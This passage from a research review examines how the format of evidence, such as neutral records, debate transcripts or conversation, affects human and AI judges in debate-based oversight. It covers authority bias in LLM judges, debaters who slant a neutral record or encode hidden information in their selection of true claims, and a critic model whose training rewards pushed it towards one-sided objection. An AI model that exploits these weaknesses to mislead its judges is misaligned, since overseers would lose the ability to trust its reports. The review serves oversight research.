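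Cutler, Dexter and Penrod came even closer to changing only the format. They showed 290 undergraduates a videotaped robbery trial that depended on an eyewitness. In one version, a mistaken identification was likely because the robber wore a disguise and had a visible weapon, the line-up took place 14 days later, and the police gave suggestive instructions. In the other, the conditions were much better. An expert psychologist then explained how such factors affect memory. Either the defence had hired the expert and the lawyers asked the questions, or the court had appointed the expert and the judge asked them. Both arrangements used the same footage of the expert's answers.

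Without an expert, 57% of participants convicted. With the court's expert, 30% did, but participants in this group were no better at distinguishing a good identification from a poor one. In signal-detection terms, the court's expert only raised the threshold for convicting. The defence's expert changed the conviction rate very little. When the prosecution hired an opposing expert too, 42% convicted. This was the only arrangement in which verdicts followed the quality of the identification significantly more closely than they did without an expert.

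Each arrangement had only about 48 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity from the court's expert. But an earlier experiment with 538 undergraduates also found that a partisan expert could help. Cutler, Penrod and Dexter found that the conditions of the crime influenced the verdict by 0.20 standard deviations without an expert, and by 0.94 when a defence expert described the relevant research in words.

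Perhaps jurors compare a partisan expert's claims with the rest of the evidence, but assume that a court-appointed expert has already done this for them. Cutler, Dexter and Penrod suggest a similar explanation. If AI judges behave the same way, they may stop evaluating the entries in a record marked as neutral. To address this, a protocol could keep the entries neutral but let each debater argue about what they mean, as each side's lawyer would with a court-appointed expert's testimony.

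Records also suit some questions better than others. Damaska distinguishes observable facts, such as how fast a car was going, from conclusions about a state of mind or whether the driver fell short of a legal standard. A neutral entry can give the speed, but whether the driver was reckless depends on inference and on the legal standard, so recording "reckless: yes" would present a judgement as a measurement.

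### Checklists and the gap between knowing and deciding

American judges often give jurors the *Telfaire* instruction, which lists factors to consider when judging an eyewitness's accuracy. Cutler, Dexter and Penrod tested a version that named 13 factors. It did not make verdicts follow the quality of the identification more closely, whether or not an expert also testified, and the trend was slightly towards following it less closely.

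The experiment with 538 undergraduates helps to explain why. The jurors remembered the evidence very well and knew that some of the conditions mattered, but they did not use them much in deciding. The presence of a disguise moved their ratings of how it affected the identification by 2.30 standard deviations, and the line-up instructions moved the corresponding ratings by 1.70. Without an expert, all the conditions together moved the verdict by only 0.20.

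Comprehension scores can therefore improve while verdicts stay the same. Juror notebooks, note-taking or a written transcript could also add only a limited amount in a trial this short, since they mainly help people remember. They could matter more in a trial that lasts for weeks. Likewise, an AI judge's ability to repeat every entry in a record shows only that the record is readable. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap in language models, which adopted solutions they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

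People do not always apply criteria they have in writing. The 20 students in Hastie's think-aloud experiment had a copy of the trial judge's instructions when they gave their verdicts, but only one fully considered every legal requirement. In the medical study by Fox and colleagues, the judge had to give a separate verdict on every fact in the list, and most of the gain came from having to do so. A checklist may work only if the procedure makes the judge complete it.

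### Probabilities and natural frequencies

Adding precise numbers to expert testimony can also lead jurors to judge worse. In the experiment with 538 undergraduates, some jurors heard the defence's expert describe the research in words, and others also heard percentages of correct and false identifications from past studies. The crime's conditions shifted verdicts by 0.94 standard deviations with words alone and by 0.08 with the percentages added. The percentages were extra content, so this was not a test of format.

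One way to present numbers more clearly is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. They are easiest to understand with a DNA match. Suppose that any one of 100,001 people could have left a trace at a crime scene, that the DNA profile of the person who left it will certainly match, and that anyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A suspect matches, and there is no other evidence. With probabilities, the calculation uses Bayes' rule:

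*P*(source | match) = *P*(match | source) × *P*(source) / *P*(match).

Here *P*(source) is 1/100,001, and *P*(match) includes both the true source and everyone who would match by coincidence. The chance that the suspect is the source is therefore about 9%. A common mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to read the 1 in 10,000 as the chance that the suspect is not the source, which would imply a 99.99% chance that they are.

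Natural frequencies turn the same facts into a short description. Of the 100,001 people, one left the trace and matches. About ten of the others also match by coincidence. The suspect is one of about 11 people who match, so the chance that the suspect is the source is about 1 in 11. By Simon's definition, this changes only the format. The counts save the reader most of the calculation and make the ten coincidental matches hard to overlook.

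A record of checks could do the same for a tool's reliability. Suppose a testing tool catches every faulty program but also flags 5% of correct ones, and 20 in every 1,000 programs are faulty. An entry in the record could read, "Of 1,000 programs like this one, the tool flags 69, and 20 of those are faulty," so that the judge wouldn't have to combine the rates. The judge would then know that a flagged program is probably correct, with about a 29% chance of being faulty.

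Using natural frequencies is also one of the few changes to a record whose effect experimenters can score without knowing who committed a crime or which debater was honest, because the calculation has a correct answer. The counts may not help a language model that already does the arithmetic reliably with percentages, but they could greatly help a weaker one that mistakes a 5% false-alarm rate for a 95% chance of a fault.

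## What have experiments on people using AI advice found?

Experiments on AI advice usually have a correct answer to score against, unlike most jury experiments. A participant sees an AI system's recommendation about, for example, whether a claim is true or whether to approve a loan, then gives a final answer that the researchers can mark. The researchers can also measure over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. In these experiments, moving the same explanations from a fixed display to a chat has made little measurable difference to accuracy, although people find false statements somewhat more believable in a conversation. Accuracy has depended more on what the display contains and whether people check it.

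### A chat against a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of explainable AI (XAI), reports the nearest human equivalent of comparing a record with a conversation. 306 people judged ten loan applications each. They first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds.

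One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which details of the application most affected the prediction or the smallest change that would have reversed it. The dashboard had a tab for each kind. A simple chatbot gave the same five kinds in reply to questions participants picked from menus, and a second version steered participants towards the details they had said were important. A third chatbot used GPT-4, which let participants type their own questions and wrote its own text about the explanations.

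| Interface | Accuracy (%) | Took correct advice after a wrong first answer (%) | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62 | 35 | 57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 50 | 29 | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 67 | 60 | 23 | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with steering | 64 | 52 | 26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63 | 48 | 11 | 62 |

The dashboard and the menu chatbot gave access to the same explanations, so comparing them comes close to testing format alone. Participants took 18 minutes longer with the menu chatbot, and neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly. Participants kept a correct first answer significantly less often with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard. But GPT-4 also wrote new text, so this comparison varies content as well as format, and He and colleagues had not included the GPT-4 group in their registered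 plan. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so the fourth column is based on at most three decisions per person.

Having explanations at all had the larger effect. Participants using any of the four interfaces gave up correct answers far more often than those who saw only the prediction. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, where people who have seen an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the details that drove the predictions.

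Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people the same dashboard and varied only the help they received. Participants predicted bicycle rentals using a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Half the participants could ask a chatbot about the charts, and half had a fixed page of questions and answers. When later asked, without help, where the model went wrong, the chatbot group was right 34% of the time and the other group 31%. The two groups' own rental predictions were about equally accurate. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a gain of ten points or so in spotting errors, and participants made only modest use of the help.

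*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) was an even smaller study, in which five people with healthcare backgrounds used both a chat assistant and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. The assistant's language model chose which analysis to run, but software printed the result through a fixed template without passing it to the language model. This design is worth copying because the language model couldn't misreport a result. Neither interface was clearly better, and five people are too few to draw conclusions about accuracy. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces.

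### The same text in a conversation

Participants in those experiments asked for information. Other researchers have shown people finished text and varied only its apparent source, a task closer to that of a judge reading a transcript.

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants saw or heard short answers to general-knowledge questions, presented as an encyclopedia page, as a chatbot typing its reply, or as speech from a voice assistant. The wording was the same in all three formats, and half the answers contained errors. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them. Participants rated how credible each answer was, and the researchers measured how much higher the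 ratings were for accurate answers than for inaccurate ones.

This gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the page in both experiments. For the typed chatbot, it was significantly smaller than for the page only in the second experiment. The results suggest that conversation narrows the gap slightly and listening narrows it more, since a listener can't go back and reread. The typed reply also appeared gradually, so it differed from the page in pace as well as apparent speaker. Removing the brand names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots, yet they found the same sentences more credible from a chatbot.

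*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers showed 405 people two true and two false health claims in Polish, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The table gives average credibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims |
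|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

People found the true claims equally credible in every format but found the false ones more credible in a conversational format, so they became worse at telling the two apart. By contrast, a conversational reply made most of the language models that Kim and Khashabi tested more likely to switch answers but hardly changed how well they distinguished good arguments from bad. The health experiment, however, varied more than format. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise, which is information about the source. The experiment also used only two false claims, so the result could depend on those particular claims.

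Conversation can make missing information more noticeable than a written listing does. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to dine at a restaurant after either hearing a conversation about it or reading a Yelp-style listing. When the restaurant's grade was missing, those who had heard the conversation were more likely to mention the gap and reacted to it more negatively. Shah and colleagues found a similar weakness of records with AI judges, which took a missing entry in an index to mean that nothing had happened. Including a row marked "not checked" for each check that nobody ran might make the gap as noticeable as an evasive answer.

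### Passages, explanations and sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared original evidence, summaries of it, and arguments about it as aids for judging difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Five groups of 16 people each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other groups also saw either ten retrieved passages, an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, explanations for both possible answers, or the passages together with the single explanation.

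Overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The averages hide a large difference that depends on whether the single explanation had reached the right answer:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right (%) | Accuracy when it was wrong (%) |
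|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both answers | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87 | 43 |

A display that helps with a reliable AI system can therefore hurt with an unreliable one. Let *q* be the share of explanations that are right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, one explanation would beat the passages when

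87*q* + 35(1 − *q*) > 79*q* + 54(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above about 70%. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time, so they came out roughly level. In a consultancy experiment the AI is wrong half the time, and the same rates would give 61% accuracy with an explanation and about 67% with the passages. These are rough figures, because each row rests on 16 people.

Showing participants both sides reduced over-reliance but lowered accuracy when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could invent support for the false side. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this as fact, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, and a reader without the passages could not tell which was right. Participants mostly chose the argument that seemed stronger. In about a quarter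 of cases, GPT-3.5 supported the same answer in both explanations despite being instructed to argue opposite sides, and participants took that answer.

People given both an explanation and the passages weren't significantly more accurate than people given only one of them. When the explanation was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. That difference could be due to chance, but some AI judges also relied on a flawed record when they had the source beside it.

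In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links to sources separately from explanations. They asked 308 people hard yes-or-no questions and showed them prepared answers from a fictional AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable links, both or neither.

| Answer came with | Participants correct when Theta was right (%) | Participants correct when Theta was wrong (%) |
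|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what a supervisor needs. Yet participants opened a link on only 22% to 28% of the questions that offered one. Some also said that the presence of links alone made an answer seem more credible, which would be harmful if the links were poor.

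Internal contradictions also reduced over-reliance. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and they concerned different questions from the other nine, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that layout could help, because a record that puts the claim next to the two figures would make the contradiction easier to spot than a paragraph that puts them several sentences apart.

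In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covers about 6,300 decisions, people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

### When is a check worth the effort?

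One explanation for these results is that people weigh the benefit of checking the AI's answer against the effort it takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. *In search of verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) makes the related argument that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they rarely let people verify its answer.

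A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose that a person thinks the advice is wrong with probability *p*, that a check would catch and correct an error with probability *s*, and that a correct decision is worth *V* more than a wrong one. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of the check in time and effort. With a 20% chance of error, a check that catches half of all errors and £1 at stake, the check is worth making only if it costs less than 10p of effort.

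A record of checks could affect every part of this calculation except the stakes. A page number makes a quotation easier to check, and a failing input makes a check of a program more likely to succeed. But a record that looks official may also lower the reader's estimate of *p*. If the reader expects errors only 5% of the time, the check is worth only 2.5p, and the reader may skip it even though it has become easier. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), earlier studies associate over-reliance with harder tasks and more elaborate explanations, which fits this account.

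Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such measures cognitive forcing functions and found that they reduced over-reliance. One such function requires people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which surveys this research, notes that cognitive forcing requires extra effort.

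Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to stop people from abandoning correct answers. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, but those who saw explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. Participants who saw only the prediction kept 57% of theirs. An early answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they may still drop it after reading a fluent argument against it.

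### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

Human supervisors usually know that an AI system performs well. This encourages automation bias, the assumption that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied both biases in oversight and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

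Recchia and colleagues began with data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had reported that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer took an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, and those who ended up with the wrong one took 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

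That strategy can beat both partners without any oversight taking place. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 47.5% and the model 70%, but together they would score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the gain disappears. (Longer conversations needn't have caused the errors, since people probably asked more about harder questions. On questions about long stories, the number of turns made no difference.)

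Two new experiments used questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have known which was right.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot freely before answering. Half first read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only questioned it were right significantly less often, at 69%, and those who had also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, much like the two-sided explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but gave no overall advantage.

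The second experiment was more like real supervision. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each possible answer, read a long answer from GPT-4, researched it online and revised their estimates. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them test its claims. The list produced no overall advantage, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 8%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

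Access to outside sources therefore didn't stop people from looking for support for an answer they had already seen. The list resembled a record with the results left blank, and people still had to find and interpret the evidence themselves. A record compiled before anyone saw GPT-4's answer, with checks that bear on both options, might reduce confirmation bias, but neither experiment tested this.

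### People judging debates

Carro and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 507 people and on AI judges, using claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. For each topic, they recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes that these never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

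In the basic version, participants chose between two such statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

This result is encouraging for debate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before debate and 53 after, and to 41 out of 80 before consultancy and 39 after. The debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if everyone had been guessing after the debate. On these counts, the 95% interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance, and the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy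 could also be chance. The experiment shows that debate changed the answers of people who started out mostly wrong, but it gives less certain evidence that the average reader of a debate can pick the true side.

Judgements that human judges held with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. When several people's separate verdicts were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

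Carro and colleagues used a design similar to that of Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also tested debate on human and AI judges and divided them by whether they began with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate, so that one debate could not influence how the person judged the next.

### Do AI judges respond as people do?

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. But the five commercial models in the table below answered correctly about 85% to 93% of the time from their own knowledge, so they had less to correct than the people, who started at 41%. In a second set of runs, the researchers told half of the AI judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a mistaken one, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%.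 An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before and after debate (%) | Assigned beliefs: before and after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |

With assigned beliefs, two of the five judges improved by seven to ten points, which is well within the uncertainty around the human figure. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that debate works for people and fails for AI judges in general. The clearest failure was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model that fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when answering from its own knowledge.

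An assigned belief is also a poor imitation of a real one. A person can drop a mistaken belief after reading a good argument, but a model still has the instruction to hold the belief in its context when it gives its verdict. Most GPT-5.2 judges assigned mistaken beliefs followed the instruction, and the group's accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after it. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with mistaken beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

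Whether a finding about people applies to an AI judge depends on what caused it. People skip checks because checking is tiring, which explains why so few participants in the study by Kim and colleagues opened a link. A model doesn't get tired, but limiting the length of its answer can have a similar effect. Lee found that models corrected more of their mistakes when they had more room to reason. A protocol can also require an AI judge to open every source, which would be unrealistic for a human supervisor with thousands of cases.

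AI judges also rely less on memory than people do. Listeners in experiments by Anderl and colleagues had trouble with spoken errors that they couldn't reread, whereas a model normally has the whole transcript available when it decides. A tidy record should therefore help an AI judge's memory less than a person's. It may still help in other ways, since Laban and colleagues found that a model's own early guesses lowered its accuracy even when a final message repeated all the facts.

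Participants who saw or heard a conversational agent reported a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being, and this went along with higher credibility ratings. AI judges also respond to social pressure, even though they have no reputation to protect within a panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges with the correct answer changed it more often than those with the wrong one, although this reversed in panels that mixed different models.

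Models must show this conformity for some reason other than embarrassment. Repetition is a likely candidate, since Hu and Qu found that repeated assertions sway models even without a speaker. If so, removing the speakers' names from a record would not protect an AI judge if the same result still appeared in several entries. Merging duplicate results into one entry would be a better precaution and would also stop a human reader from counting the same evidence twice.

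## Can debaters exploit a record that looks neutral?

Merging duplicates removes one way a record can mislead, but a record of accurate, distinct entries can still favour one side. In the ferry example, the first debater might request checks on the takings, the passenger numbers and the date the bridge opened, while nobody requests the boiler's inspection report. Wording can also favour one side. "The boiler passed an inspection in 1929" and "The boiler last passed an inspection in 1929" could both be true, but the second suggests a later failure. Order can suggest a cause, for instance if the bridge's opening is listed just before the fall in takings.

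*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how selective evidence can mislead. A study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The paper suggests adding an opponent who looks for contrary evidence. An opponent also helps with claims that something doesn't exist. Proving from quotations that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require a list of every president's occupations, but in a debate the claim stands unless the opponent finds a counterexample.

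### Choosing among true statements

A debater has a reason to expose an opponent's omission if it affects the verdict, but less reason if it affects something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to assess. Someone who later used the transcript to decide who should pay for the damage would be relying on a one-sided selection of evidence.

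A simple example is a program that searches a long list for any marked entry. The hidden fact is which half of the list holds three-quarters of the marked entries. The program always returns a correct entry, but an observer who guesses that it came from the half with more marked entries will be right 75% of the time. After three independent searches, an observer who picks the half that produced most of the results will be right 84% of the time.

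The main result concerns a debate about a long computation. At each round, one debater reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. The opponent can challenge the report, and the judge then checks only that step. Suppose the debater shifts every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if

Δ < 1/(16*d*),

the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself answers yes. Here *d* is 150 times a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the computation is to small errors. Over *T* rounds, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

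min(1, Δ²*T*).

Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles this minimum until it levels off. The proof assumes that the hidden fact is uncertain at the start and that no step has a nearly certain outcome.

The theorem shows that accurate statements and a correct verdict do not determine what else a transcript conveys. It doesn't show that any judge reaches a false conclusion, because the hidden fact in the model is true and the measure is mutual information, which captures what an ideal observer could infer. A weak judge might miss the signal. Holland and colleagues mention that one could measure distorted beliefs instead, but they prove nothing about them.

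With *K* = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after more than five million rounds. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, but a debate with three speeches per side is clearly far shorter. Each round is also just a single number. A speech offers far more choices, and we can't use the model to estimate how much a debater could convey through them.

### Does neutral wording lend unearned authority?

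There is little evidence that a neutral tone alone persuades AI judges. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that the models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a web page was to the question and largely ignored whether it had a neutral tone or scientific references. Newer experiments find larger effects from confident assertions and from labels that make a source sound reliable.

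In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug. The judges could check the facts themselves by running code, querying databases or searching the web. They then judged the same cases again with a note claiming that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The false notes overturned between 11% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 38% (Claude Opus 4.7) of a judge's initially correct verdicts.

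Many of these judges had found the right evidence. In one case, an agent had described a museum's erhu, a Chinese fiddle, as a huqin, the family of instruments the erhu belongs to. The judge established both facts with and without the note. It called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the work in two of three runs without the note, but called it a factual error and failed the work every time with the note.

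Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. According to the note, the attempt contained all of them. The table shows how many of the previously unmarked kinds the judge marked after seeing the note.

| What varied | Version | Newly marked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8 |
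| Source | Reviewer | 68.5 |
| Source | None named | 61.9 |
| Source | Automated checker | 53.5 |
| Source | Earlier AI judge | 38.1 |
| Confidence of an automated checker | "Definitely" | 62.4 |
| Confidence of an automated checker | "Likely" | 40.9 |
| Confidence of an automated checker | "Appearing to" | 35.3 |
| Confidence of an automated checker | "Possibly" | 21.9 |

A note that listed the errors but asked the judge to verify them had an effect of only 22% to 24%. Attributing the claim to an automated checker made it less persuasive than giving no source, so naming a tool doesn't always add authority. The models tested by Kawada and Kellis, by contrast, trusted tools more than users. These percentages measure influence on the judge rather than the judge's error, because nobody had established which kinds of error were present.

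The notes gave false verdicts, while an accurate record gives true results, so the experiment is most relevant to records that include conclusions. A judge who reads "200 rows found" must still decide whether the task is complete, whereas "Requirements unmet" already states that it isn't, in the kind of flat statement that influenced these judges most.

Ordinary record labels can have similar effects. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), open models adopted the same wrong answer least often when its source was hedged and most often when it came from a verified source. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found that adding a citation, real or fabricated, made seven models produce more false statements, while the prestige of the cited venue hardly mattered. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), prestigious sources moved four models towards clearly false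 claims but away from claims worded in absolute terms.

A supervisor probably won't detect this influence by reading the judge's reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose between two answers with invented labels about who had written them. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" on factual questions changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its explanations.

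### Who compiles the record?

A debater who writes the entries has a motive to slant them, but taking a side can also affect people whose job is to be objective. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

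In real trials, lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that field data can reveal partiality but not its cause. Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides, so their result suggests that working for a side influenced the experts' scores. Those scores would have looked neutral in a record because each was a number from a recognised instrument.

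Telling an AI system to be impartial may not be enough if its rewards favour one side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a single model to solve maths problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered. This critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

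### Better advocates and the order of arguments

Debaters also differ in skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, decided the cases. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if advocacy made no difference. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won 63% to 90% of the time against the weakest.

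These cases had no agreed right answer, so a win for the better advocate wasn't necessarily a mistake. Some of the advantage came from legal content. When a model argued against itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the real arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The judges may also have responded to features that experts don't value. They found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed on which argument was better in only 100 of 180 pairs. A record would remove much of an advocate's style, but the advocate's choice of points could still shape the record.

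Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, but some of these changes are noise. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided cases without any arguments, using the larger of its two reasoning budgets, it gave its most common answer 92% of the time. Two runs of such a judge would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, so the 11% of its verdicts that changed may not reflect order at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with its larger budget, gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, which is probably a real effect.

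The judge with the highest reversal rate, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, was also among the least affected by the quality of the advocate. Suttle and Lillis suggest it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. A record that makes a judge less responsive to skilled debaters may therefore not be an improvement if the judge no longer responds to the strength of the evidence.

### What countermeasures cost

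**Letting someone else choose the checks.** If the judge or a third party chooses the checks, debaters can't fill the record with favourable results. But a weak judge may not know what to check, and a neutral investigator may search less hard than a debater who is losing, as the law students did in the experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker. As a compromise, both debaters could nominate claims and a third party could choose which ones to check. The forensic results are a reason to hide who nominated each claim, as the tribunal hid the proposer's identity from its auditor. This arrangement takes extra model calls, and the wording of a claim may still reveal who nominated it.

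Giving each side the same number of checks stops either from flooding the record, but it can also create a false balance. If fifteen relevant facts point to the bridge and five to the boiler, five checks each would make the two explanations look equally well supported. The number of entries may itself sway judges, in different directions for different judges. In the study by Suttle and Lillis, one version of Gemini 3 Pro sided with the advocate who made more arguments 43% of the time, while one version of Qwen3-8B did so 59% of the time.

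Marking entries for relevance could warn the judge when a true result supports neither answer. Such results were behind many of the errors in Maiorino's pilot. But relevance is often the very thing the debaters disagree about, and the judge could give a simple label as much undeserved trust as the notes received. Each entry could instead include both debaters' estimates of how likely the result would be under each answer. That would make the record longer and bring some of the argument back into it.

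**Telling the judge to be sceptical.** Brown and colleagues added an instruction that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct verdicts that a note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. The share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. If *a* is the share of disagreements with the note in which the judge is right, the instruction helps when

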